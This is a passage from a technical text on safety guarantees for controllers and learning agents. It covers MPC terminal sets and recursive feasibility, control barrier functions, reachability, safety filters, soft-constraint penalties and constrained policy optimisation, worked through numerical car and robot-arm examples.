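In the earlier example, a car moving at 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s² cannot stop before a wall 30 m away, but a plan that looks only one second ahead still satisfies every constraint. The wall first affects such plans when it is less than 20 m away. Below 17.5 m, the distance the car travels in one second of full braking, no plan satisfies the constraints. If the car brakes fully from 17.5 m, it hits the wall at 15 m/s (20² − 2·5·17.5 = 225 = 15²).

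Simulated robot arms fail in the same way. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari et al., 2026) tested an arm reaching for a target close to a ball and the ground, from 400 random starting positions. With a horizon of 15 steps of 5 ms and constraints only on the predicted states, almost 70% of attempts ended in a collision or at a joint limit. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2026) simulated a seven-joint arm with weakened motors and a heavy load. Ordinary MPC avoided an obstacle in 53% of trials with a horizon of 0.24 s and in 84% with 0.6 s.

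For the car, a horizon slightly longer than the 4 seconds it takes to stop would solve the problem. But as Lunardi and colleagues point out, nobody knows the necessary length for most systems, and planning that far ahead may take too long.

### Terminal sets and recursive feasibility

Engineers therefore require the last predicted state x(N) to lie in an invariant set X_f. For the car, X_f can be the set of states from which it can still stop, v²/(2b) ≤ d, where b is the braking rate. Full braking keeps the car in this set. With b = 5 m/s², a car braking from 20 m/s covers 1.975 m in 0.1 s and slows to 19.5 m/s. Its stopping distance falls by the same 1.975 m, from 40 m to 38.025 m.

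This constraint gives the planner recursive feasibility, which means that if an admissible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one. Let κ be a terminal controller, a rule that keeps the system in X_f without breaking any limit. For the car, κ is full braking.

1. At some step the planner has an admissible plan u(0), ..., u(N−1), whose last state x(N) is in X_f.
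2. The agent carries out u(0). Because the model is exact, the real next state is the predicted x(1).
3. Shift the rest of the plan forward and append the terminal controller's action. The new candidate is u(1), ..., u(N−1), κ(x(N)).
4. The candidate passes through x(1), ..., x(N), which satisfied the constraints in the old plan or lie in X_f. The appended action is within the actuator limits and leads to another state in X_f.
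5. The candidate is therefore an admissible plan for the new problem. The same argument applies at every later step.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It can plan to hold its speed for 0.5 s and then brake fully for 0.5 s. That plan ends with the car moving at 17.5 m/s, 30.625 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. One step later the car is 48 m away. The candidate plan is now to hold speed for 0.4 s, then brake for the 0.5 s already planned plus another 0.1 s.

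The planner doesn't have to use this candidate, and will usually find a lower-cost plan. But if the optimiser finds nothing admissible in time, the agent can fall back on the candidate by continuing with the old plan and the terminal controller, so only the first problem has to be solved.

No step of the proof uses the stage cost ℓ or the terminal cost Φ. An engineer could replace both with a neural network, or with random numbers, and every accepted plan would still satisfy the constraints and leave an admissible plan for the next step. The cost only determines which admissible plan the agent picks. This independence from the cost is the main reason to state safety limits as constraints, and a later section examines how far it still holds when parts of the agent are learned.

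### The size of the terminal set

The set of stationary states is also invariant, and engineers usually know it without calculation. But if every one-second plan has to end at a standstill, the car can never exceed 5 m/s, even on an empty road. Lunardi and colleagues tested such a planner. It never failed at the reaching task, but its total cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with about 15–18% for planners with larger, approximate safe sets.

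The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that a small terminal set also restricts where the agent can start. In the earlier one-variable system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with u limited to between −1 and 1, the largest invariant set runs from −5 to 5, since 1.2·5 − 1 = 5 and no allowed control can stop a larger state from growing. The controller from the Riccati equation, u = −0.79x, respects the limit on u only up to |x| = 1.26. With that smaller range as the terminal set, a three-step planner can start from at most |x| = 2.8 and a ten-step planner from at most 4.4. With the largest invariant set as the terminal set, a planner with any horizon can start from anywhere up to |x| = 5.

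For linear systems, a computer can find the set for a given controller using a procedure that Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data*. It starts with all permitted states, removes those from which the controller breaks a limit or takes the system out of the set, and repeats until no more states are removed. Longer horizons can make up for a small set but take more computing. In their two-variable example, 50 steps of control took 3.25 s of computation with a three-step horizon and 8.53 s with a ten-step horizon.

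Shrinking an invariant set as a precaution can destroy its invariance. Suppose an engineer keeps only the states in X_f where the car drives at 10 m/s or more. The car can't stay in this set, because it must eventually slow down for the wall. The proof that relies on the shifted plan then fails, even though the car can still stop from every state in the set. Lunardi and colleagues use this ability to stop: when their planner finds no new plan, the arm follows the old one while the computer works out a stopping manoeuvre from the old plan's last state. They prove that the arm never breaks a limit if a stopping manoeuvre exists from every state in the set and the computer finds it in time.

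### The terminal cost as a Lyapunov function

Staying safe is not the same as reaching the goal. To prove that the agent converges to its target, the engineer also needs a condition on the costs. In the terminal set, each step under the terminal controller must lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step:

```
Φ(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ Φ(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x))      for every x in X_f
```

This makes Φ a Lyapunov function for the terminal controller, meaning a function that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step. Lee explains that the shifted plan's cost is at most the previous optimal cost minus the stage cost just incurred, and that the new optimal cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. The planner's optimal cost therefore also falls at every step until the system reaches the target. *On the Approximation of Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator Problems*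 (2018) uses this optimal cost as a Lyapunov function.

The Riccati terminal cost satisfies the condition with equality. In the one-variable system with q = r = 1, the terminal cost is 1.95x². From x = 1, the controller applies u = −0.79 and the next state is 0.41. The terminal cost falls from 1.95 to 0.32, and this drop of 1.63 equals the stage cost, 1 + 0.79².

A trained critic used as the terminal cost comes with no such condition, so the engineer loses the convergence proof but keeps the safety proof. A bad critic could leave the car parked 60 m from the wall forever, but that would not violate any constraint.

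### Disturbances and tube MPC

The proof so far assumes that the next state exactly matches the prediction. If braking can be anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the engineer has to plan for 4 m/s² so that the guarantee covers the whole range, and the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop instead of 40. When the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car stops 10 m short.

The worst case is easy to find here, because harder braking always leaves the car slower and farther from the wall. In other systems, a disturbance that is harmless in one state can be dangerous in another. Tube MPC handles this by planning a nominal path, one without disturbances, and surrounding it with a tube that contains every path the disturbances could cause. A feedback term corrects deviations from the nominal path:

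```
u = u_nominal + K(x − x_nominal)
```

For a linear model, the deviation e then follows e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k), where w is the disturbance. Suppose w lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the one-variable system. The Riccati controller shrinks each deviation to 41% of its size before the next disturbance is added, so the deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.17. Without feedback, the same disturbances could produce a deviation of 2.6 after ten steps.

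Constraint tightening subtracts this margin from the limits. If the real state must stay below 4, the nominal state must stay below 3.83. The feedback term also uses some of the control, so the nominal action is limited to 0.87 instead of 1. The shift-and-append argument then applies to the nominal path, and the real state never leaves the tube, so it can't break the original limits. Terminal sets and terminal costs keep their roles in this version, as *Tube-based Robust Model Predictive Control for a Distributed Parameter System* (2020) sets out.

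Some planners tolerate small disturbances without tightened constraints. *Linear model predictive control based on polyhedral control Lyapunov functions* (2012) proves that one such planner stays feasible as long as disturbances and measurement errors are below some positive bound. To rely on this, an engineer must also show that the bound is larger than the disturbances and errors that occur in practice.

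### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the plan with a condition on the current action. For the car, a suitable function is the distance that would be left over after braking to a stop at rate b:

```
h = d − v²/(2b)
```

The safe set is h ≥ 0. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at the rate

```
dh/dt = −v − v·u/b = −v(1 + u/b)
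```

At full braking, u = −b, this rate is zero. With any weaker braking h falls. The barrier condition limits how fast it may fall:

```
dh/dt ≥ −γh        for the car:   u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)
```

Here γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In the general definition, any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0 can replace γh. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action that satisfies the condition. Invariance follows because, when the condition holds with γh, h can fall no faster than an exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

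With b = 4 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when the wall is 100 m away. At 90 m it may no longer accelerate, at 70 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 m it must brake fully. As long as h ≥ 0, the condition never requires more than full braking, so some permitted action always satisfies it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) introduced this form of the condition because the earlier one, dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, was too restrictive. For the car, the earlier condition would require full braking at any distance from the wall.

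For many mechanical systems the condition is linear in the action. The controller can then find the safe action closest to the desired one, u_des, by solving a small quadratic program at each instant:

```
minimise over u:    (u − u_des)²
subject to          −v(1 + u/b) ≥ −γh
                    −b ≤ u ≤ u_max
```

Ames and colleagues applied such programs to adaptive cruise control, with reaching a set speed as a soft constraint and keeping a safe distance from the car ahead as a hard one. They began with a time-headway rule, h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap to the car ahead and v is the controlled car's speed. In simulation the controller kept this distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. They then limited acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravitational acceleration and derived a new barrier from the braking distances of both cars. With this barrier, the car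 started braking earlier and respected every limit. For lane keeping, they applied the same kind of formula to sideways motion, with 0.9 m as the largest permitted distance from the centre of the lane.

The headway rule shows why a barrier has to account for actuator limits. A car at 20 m/s that is 36 m from a wall satisfies the rule exactly, so h = 0. To keep h from falling further, it would have to brake at 11 m/s², more than twice the deceleration its brakes can produce. Ames and colleagues left open the problem of how to construct barriers that respect actuator limits in general systems. Even when h is suitable, a poor choice of γ can leave the program without a solution, as *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows for cruise control with several barriers at once. In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*,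 Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) put barrier conditions inside an MPC problem and had to soften them to avoid this, so their method doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Engineers have to guess a barrier function and then check it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set directly from the model and the limits. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. (This l is not the stage cost ℓ.) For the car, l(x) = d. The safety value function V(x) is the worst margin the system will ever have, starting from x and making the best possible effort to stay safe. In discrete time it satisfies a Bellman equation:

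```
V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) )
```

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. The agent chooses the action that makes the worst margin from the next state on as large as possible. This equation takes a minimum where the Bellman equation for a cost takes a sum, so a long stretch of safe driving can't compensate for one collision.

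A computer solves the equation by starting with V = l everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round extends the lookahead by one step. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, with brakes of 5 m/s², the worst margin is 12.5 m over the first second, 0 m over two seconds and −7.5 m over three. From four seconds on it is −10 m, because the car would need 10 m more to stop. The one-second planner at the start of this section in effect relied on the 12.5 m margin.

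For a disturbance w from a known range, the equation becomes a game in which w always does the most harm:

```
V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) )
```

With braking anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the value at 30 m is 30 − 50 = −20 m.

Wang and colleagues prove that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible invariant set. A negative V means that every sequence of actions from that state eventually leads to a violation, so no invariant set can contain it. *Contract2Reach* (2026) uses the complementary set for a fixed period, which consists of the states from which failure within that period is unavoidable. For a car at 20 m/s and a period of one second, these are the states less than 17.5 m from the wall.

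### Predictive safety filters and how the methods relate

A predictive safety filter makes the shift-and-append argument available to agents that don't plan with constraints themselves, such as a neural network that outputs actions directly. At each step it solves an MPC problem with the usual dynamics, constraints and terminal set, but with a different cost:

```
minimise over u(0), ..., u(N−1):    ‖u(0) − u_proposed‖²
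```

If the proposed action can start an admissible plan, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that can. Suppose a network proposes to hold 20 m/s, and the filter assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s². At 52 m from the wall the filter allows the action, because the car will be at 50 m one step later and can still stop. At 51 m it substitutes braking at about 2 m/s², and from the next step on it applies full braking. The barrier condition with γ = 0.5 starts to slow the same car at 90 m, so the predictive filter intervenes later but more abruptly.

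Model predictive shielding, another method that Lunardi and colleagues describe, simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state instead of solving an optimisation problem. If the backup policy reaches a known safe set, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy for that step. The engineer doesn't have to certify the backup policy in advance, because the simulation checks it each time. But the simulation may have to run far ahead, and a proposing policy that ignores safety can trigger the backup often.

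Mao and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an MPC controller, using only 100 examples in one test. They then filtered its output to allow only safe actions that provably leave a safe action available at the next step. The proof holds even if the network imitates the MPC controller badly, because the proof relies only on the linear model and the constraints. In that test, 50 steps took 1.20 s of computation, compared with 8.53 s for the ten-step MPC controller.

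All filters correct one action at a time, and Wu and Drgoňa (2026) warn in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* that such corrections can make the whole trajectory worse. They aim instead to prove that a network trained offline needs no filter. They assume, among other things, that a sequence of actions satisfying the barrier condition exists from every safe starting state, so they also need the safe set to be invariant.

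MPC with a terminal set, barrier functions and reachability all rely on an invariant set. For the car, the terminal set v²/(2b) ≤ d, the barrier set h ≥ 0 and the reachability set V ≥ 0 contain the same states. The methods differ in when they do the computation. Reachability computes the largest invariant set in advance. A barrier function describes an invariant set, perhaps a smaller one, by a formula that a controller can check immediately. MPC needs only a small set in advance, and extends it during operation by searching for plans that lead into it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that engineers can combine the methods by using a reachability solution as the terminal constraint of an MPC problem, the switching rule of a filter or a candidate for a barrier function.

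### What fails when an assumption is false

The proofs depend on five assumptions. In each row of the table, one assumption is false, and the car starts braking at the last moment its proof allows. In every row except the first, the engineer has planned for brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², so braking starts at 50 m.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Example | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
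| Exact model | The real next state is not the predicted one, so the shifted plan may be inadmissible | Planned for exactly 5 m/s², starts at 40 m, gets 4 | 8.9 m/s |
| Disturbance bound | The real state leaves the tube | Brakes deliver 3 m/s² | 10 m/s |
| State estimate | The planner checks the constraints for the wrong state | True speed is 22 m/s, not 20 | 9.2 m/s |
| Correct failure set | The proof is valid, but for the wrong limits | The wall is 2 m nearer than on the map | 4 m/s |
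| Solver finishes in time | The agent has no new action when it needs one | Braking starts 0.3 s late | 6.9 m/s |

Small errors have large effects because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of the stopping distance. With an error of 2 m in 50 m, the car still collides at 4 m/s.

Engineers can account for most of these errors in the proof if they know how large the errors can be. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² or more, with a true speed of up to 22 m/s and a delay of up to 0.3 s, needs at most 484/8 + 6.6 = 67.1 m to stop, and another 2 m if the map may be off by 2 m. For uncertain state estimates, *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023) replaces each predicted state with a set of possible states and applies the terminal constraint to the last set. But each allowance increases the distance the car must keep, and none helps against an obstacle missing from the failure set.

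Lunardi and colleagues tested the effect of model errors by randomly changing the masses and inertias of the simulated arm. Failures increased with the size of the error, but larger safety margins at the joints and obstacles reduced the number of failures. The margins were tuned by hand, so these results are experimental evidence rather than a proof that the constraints hold for a stated set of disturbances.

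The assumption about the solver is hard to meet in practice. To keep up with the robot, Lunardi and colleagues run only one iteration of the optimisation at each step, so the result may break a constraint. Their program therefore checks the important limits and returns to the previous plan if the new one fails. On a real arm, the complete control cycle missed its 10 ms deadline in 8% of steps, which they attribute partly to slow Python code. Wang and colleagues based a terminal constraint on a learned safety value function. In 72 of their 83 failed simulation trials, the optimiser failed to satisfy this constraint while the arm was still in the set that the function classed as safe. In theory, an admissible plan exists from every state in an exact safe set, but an optimiser for nonconvex problems may not find it.

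Exact reachability also becomes impossible to compute as the number of state variables grows. The standard method stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables, distance and speed, need 10,000 points, four variables need 100 million and six need a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. The arm that Wang and colleagues used has 14 variables (seven joint angles and seven joint speeds), which would need 10²⁸ points. Even a feasible grid gives only an approximation, because an exact solution would need infinitely small steps in space and time (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026). For systems too large for a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, and the proof that V ≥ 0 describes an invariant set no longer applies.

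## Proofs of bounded violation when constraints become costs

The proofs for hard constraints don't carry over to a guardrail objective because, like any soft constraint, it only penalizes unsafe plans. Even so, *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint* (Alamir and Pannocchia, 2020) describes softening constraints as the common approach in real applications. How much violation remains depends on the penalty's shape and weight and on the rest of the cost function.

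### When a penalty works as well as a constraint

Suppose a planner chooses a number x to minimise −wx subject to x ≤ 1, where w is positive. The cost falls as x grows, so the solution is x = 1. If a linear penalty ρs replaces the constraint, with slack variable s = max(0, x−1), each extra unit of x beyond 1 lowers the original cost by w and adds ρ. The minimum stays at x = 1 if ρ is greater than w, but if ρ is less than w, the total cost keeps falling and x grows without limit.

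With a quadratic penalty ρ(x−1)² for x above 1, the minimum is at x = 1 + w/(2ρ). For w = 10 and ρ = 100, the violation is 0.05. Doubling ρ halves the violation, but no finite ρ removes it. The penalty's slope is zero at x = 1, so a small enough violation always reduces the task cost by more than the penalty it adds.

The threshold w in the linear case is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the engineer relaxed the limit. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) states the general result, the exact penalty theorem. The theorem assumes that the cost and constraints are convex, that the hard-constrained problem has a solution, and that suitable multipliers exist. Under these assumptions, the soft problem has exactly the same solutions as the hard one if the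 linear weight is greater than the largest multiplier, even with an added quadratic penalty.

In MPC, the multipliers depend on the current state. Take the earlier system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), a one-step plan with cost ½u², and the limit x(1) ≤ 4. To stay within the limit, the planner needs u = −0.2 from x = 3.5, where the multiplier is 0.2, and u = −0.8 from x = 4, where it is 0.8. If a linear penalty with weight 0.5 replaces the limit, the planner still finds the hard-constrained solution from 3.5, but from 4 it chooses u = −0.5 and ends at 4.3, above the limit. Jerez and colleagues point out that the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all starting states for which the hard-constrained problem has a solution. Engineers usually don't know this number, so they tune the weight by hand.

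The theorem doesn't cover planners with neural-network models, because their optimization problems are generally not convex. A multiplier measures only the slope of the task cost at the limit. If a shortcut half a unit beyond the limit lowers the task cost by 20, a penalty of 10 per unit adds only 5, so the planner takes the shortcut even if the task cost is flat at the limit.

### Bounds that shrink as the weight grows

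An engineer who doesn't know the multipliers can still bound the violation by comparing the chosen plan with a safe one. Suppose a safe plan costs 50 and no plan has a task cost below zero. If the optimiser finds a plan whose total cost, including the penalty, is no more than 50, the penalty is at most 50. With a linear penalty of weight ρ, the total violation is at most 50/ρ, which is 0.5 for ρ = 100 and 0.05 for ρ = 1,000. With a quadratic penalty, the same argument limits the squared violation to 50/ρ. The bound holds without convexity but requires a safe plan.

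Alamir and Pannocchia use this kind of comparison for a controller that minimises running costs instead of the distance to a target. They weight the last predicted step heavily and prove that the operating cost and the remaining movement at that step differ from those of the best steady operation by at most a constant divided by the weight. Extending the result to later planning cycles requires a further assumption, which they call "obviously very difficult to check".

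Disturbances can push the system past a limit whatever the planner does. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, soften the starting point of the plan rather than each constraint. The planner may pretend that the system is in a nearby state from which a fully admissible plan exists, and pays a penalty with weight ρ for the difference between that state and the measured one. They prove that

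```
sum of dist(x(k), X)²  ≤  c₁·dist(x(0), X_N)²  +  c₂/ρ  +  c₃·(sum of ‖w(k)‖²)
```

Here X is the set of permitted states, X_N is the set of states from which the hard-constrained problem has a solution, and w(k) is the disturbance at step k. If the system starts in X_N and there are no disturbances, only c₂/ρ remains, so a large enough weight ρ makes the total squared violation arbitrarily small. Increasing ρ doesn't reduce the other two terms, but even a very large ρ doesn't loosen the bound, because the constants don't depend on it. Köhler and Zeilinger contrast this with standard soft constraints, where a large penalty can weaken stability under disturbances.

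They call their bound "largely qualitative", since the violation it allows is hard to calculate even when the size of the disturbances is known. The main theorem also assumes a system that settles without feedback, meaning that two copies with different starting states converge if they receive the same control inputs. The theorem doesn't cover cars, because two cars 10 m apart with identical pedal movements stay 10 m apart. An extension covers systems that need feedback to settle, but it requires soft limits on the control input, which can be exceeded for a penalty, and a car can't brake harder than its brakes allow.

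Softening the state limits doesn't always prevent infeasibility either, because many soft-constrained planners keep a hard terminal set. In a simulated mass-spring system, Köhler and Zeilinger found that one such planner had no solution from starting states more than 2% beyond the edge of X_N. Their own planner had a solution from a state four times as far out as the edge.

### Costs that become infinite at the limit

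Funnel MPC uses a penalty that grows without bound as the system approaches the limit. Its task is to keep the tracking error e, the difference between an output and its reference, below a width ψ(t) that may change over time. Könitzer, Kirchhoff and Berger (2026), in *Funnel MPC for port-Hamiltonian systems*, give the usual stage cost:

```
‖e‖² / (ψ² − ‖e‖²) + λ‖u‖²     if ‖e‖ < ψ
infinite                        otherwise
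```

The first term of the cost is 0.33 when the error is half the permitted width, 4.3 at 90%, and 49 at 99%. Könitzer and colleagues prove that a trajectory has a finite total cost exactly when its error stays inside the funnel. Touching the boundary even for an instant makes the total infinite, because the error approaches the boundary at a limited speed and so spends enough time nearby for the growing cost to add up without bound. A planner that always carries out a plan with finite cost therefore keeps the error inside the funnel without an explicit constraint.

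This cost has a slope everywhere inside the funnel, so it would suit LeCun's requirement that planners can follow the slope of every guardrail. The program must include the "infinite otherwise" case, though, because the fraction becomes negative outside the funnel (−5.8 at 110% of the width). Without that case, an optimiser that tests states at separate instants could jump across the boundary and find a plan that looks excellent because its cost is negative.

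An infinite cost rules out unsafe plans, but it doesn't ensure that a safe plan exists. The car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s still has one-second plans with a finite cost, though it can no longer stop in time. Könitzer and colleagues rule out such situations by assuming that the system is linear, the model is exact, the control directly sets how fast the output changes, and the control limit is large enough. The planner can then always keep the error at its current fraction of the funnel's width, such as 60%. This plan has a finite cost and is available at every step, which gives recursive feasibility without a terminal set and with any horizon at least as long as the time between replanning steps.

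In their simulation of a mass on a spring, the control limit was 100, but following the reference exactly would take a constant force of only 1. A controller with that much spare force can correct almost any error at once. The car has no such reserve, and its brakes affect its distance only by changing its speed.

*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems, including those where the control acts on the output indirectly. The basic proof again assumes a perfect model and no disturbances. To remove these assumptions, Dennstädt adds a feedback controller that needs no model and acts more strongly as the error approaches the boundary. Its simplest form is −e/(ψ² − ‖e‖²). For systems with certain structural properties, the combination keeps the error inside the funnel despite bounded disturbances and model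 errors. Without a model, however, an engineer can't calculate in advance how much control the feedback will need.

### Weights that a configurator can change

LeCun's configurator changes the weights of cost terms while the agent runs. The table shows what happens in the earlier example if the configurator raises the task weight w from 10 to 25 and leaves the guardrail unchanged. The limit is still x = 1.

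| Penalty added to −wx | Solution for w = 10 | Solution for w = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 20·max(0, x−1) | x = 1 | x grows without limit |
| Quadratic: 100(x−1)² above 1 | x = 1.05 | x = 1.125 |
| Funnel: x²/(1−x²), infinite from x = 1 | x = 0.78 | x = 0.86 |

The linear penalty fully enforces the limit until w passes 20, after which it no longer enforces it. With the quadratic penalty, the violation grows in proportion to w. The funnel penalty keeps x below 1 for every w and every positive penalty weight, but the distance to the limit shrinks. With w = 10 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the solution is x = 0.98, which leaves little room for model error.

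A safety proof for a finite linear guardrail therefore needs a fixed upper limit on the task weights and a fixed lower limit on the guardrail's weight. It also needs a limit on how steeply the critic's predicted costs vary between states, because retraining that doubles this steepness has the same effect as doubling a task weight, even if the configurator leaves the weights unchanged.

Experiments confirm that the useful range of weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe region. The robot violated the constraint massively with a penalty weight of 1, while a weight of 5 prevented violations but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

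### Budgets for expected cost

Choosing a budget for the expected safety cost, as in a CMDP, avoids this tuning. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions that may include chance, to solve

```
maximise    J(π)   = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + ... ]
subject to  J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + ... ] ≤ d
```

Here r is the reward and c is the safety cost at each step, γ is a discount factor below 1, and d is the budget.

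As the earlier example of unsafe trips showed, a budget on expected cost permits rare disasters, and even an optimal policy for the CMDP may include them. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 can take a cautious route with reward 10 and no safety cost, or a risky one with reward 20 and a safety cost of 100. The optimal policy takes the risky route on a random 1% of trips, which gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 10.1, compared with 10 for always taking the cautious route. The designer can make disasters rarer by assigning them a higher cost or lowering the budget, but the constraint still permits some as long as the cost is finite and the budget is positive.

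Discounting also gives late disasters little weight. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision 50 seconds into a drive counts for only 0.7% of its undiscounted cost.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a CMDP turns the constraint back into a cost, with a weight λ that the algorithm adjusts:

```
minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π:    J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

after each policy update:                λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C(π) − d))
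```

The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is below it. If the process converges, λ is the constraint's multiplier and the policy meets the budget. Before then, λ may be too small to keep the policy within budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the step size α is 0.01, and the policy's cost stays at 60 until λ reaches 5. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.5 per update, so the agent runs at six times its budget for ten updates.

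*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) and several other papers criticise this lack of safety during training. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that even the final policy has little guarantee of safety in practice. For a fixed policy, the minimising λ is infinite if the policy is over budget and zero if it is under, so the result depends heavily on the step size.

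A policy can also become unsafe again after a long safe period. In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method roughly met the budget until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and exceeded the budget while the multiplier adjusted. In a simpler version of the task, starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the agent within its budget but could greatly reduce its reward.

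### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to control the cost at every update. CPO estimates the next policy's cost from runs of the current policy and accepts only changes for which this estimate is within the budget. The estimate becomes less accurate as the policies move apart, because the new policy visits different states. CPO therefore also limits the average difference between their action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a small number δ. For each update from a policy that allows such a step, Achiam and colleagues prove

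```
J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1−γ)²
```

If the agent follows the new policy for one action and then returns to the old policy, its expected future cost may change. The number ε is the largest such change, up or down, over all starting states.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the excess term is about 1,400, but the discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100 if each step costs at most 1. The bound therefore holds even for a policy that is unsafe at every step. To bring the excess down to 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller. Even with a shorter effective horizon, at γ = 0.9, the excess is 12.7, still above the maximum possible cost of 10.

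Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the budget, but its steps would be impractically small. The algorithm they run approximates the bounded update with linear and quadratic formulas and estimates costs from samples, and the bound accounts for neither source of error. To compensate, they check each step, make a recovery update when no step is admissible, and add a safety margin to the cost based on a learned prediction of whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. CPO stayed close to its budgets in their experiments, which is better evidence for the method than the numerical value of the bound.

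Later variants change what the budget limits. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the worst violation in a run instead of the total, but still only in expectation. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) is designed to enforce limits with high probability, but it also needs recovery updates because approximation errors can break those limits.

### Zero or bounded violation during learning

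Some algorithms have stronger proofs for small problems. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps each, with a finite number of states and actions. Several earlier algorithms have a proved bound on total violation that grows roughly as √K, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, but the bound puts no fixed limit on the total.

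The zero-violation algorithm starts from a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. It adds a margin to every estimated cost and shrinks the margin as the agent gathers data. It repeats the known policy until the margins are small enough, then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose estimated cost plus margin is within the budget. With a probability the designer chooses, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the budget. "Zero violation" refers to this expected cost, so individual episodes can still contain accidents.

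The margins are very large for all but tiny problems. Suppose the car's distance and speed form a grid of 10,000 states, an episode has 100 steps, the known policy has zero cost and the budget is 1. The margin per step is about a million times √(Z/n), where n is the number of relevant observations and Z is a logarithmic factor greater than 1. The agent must repeat the known policy for more than 10¹⁶ episodes before the margins over an episode total less than 0.5, as required for it to try anything else.

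If the agent knows the expected cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, Liu, Zhou and colleagues can't guarantee zero violation, but they prove that the total violation stays below a number that doesn't depend on K, the number of episodes. This total is a signed sum, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones. With a budget of 1, a hundred episodes with an expected cost of 0 followed by fifty with an expected cost of 3 count as zero violation.

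### Limiting the probability of a high cost

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the expected budget with a limit on the tail: the total cost of a run may exceed L with probability at most p. Estimating a small probability directly takes many runs, because most runs contain no violation. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost instead. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and it guarantees the limit whenever μ ≤ L and

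```
(1/p − 1)·σ² ≤ (L − μ)²
```

For p = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below L. If the costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

The condition also depends on severity, unlike a plain limit on probability. With L = 10 and p = 0.02, a plain limit would let the agent in the earlier example take the risky route on 2% of trips, twice as often as the expected budget did. The Cantelli condition allows it on only about one trip in 5,000, because a cost of 100 adds so much variance.

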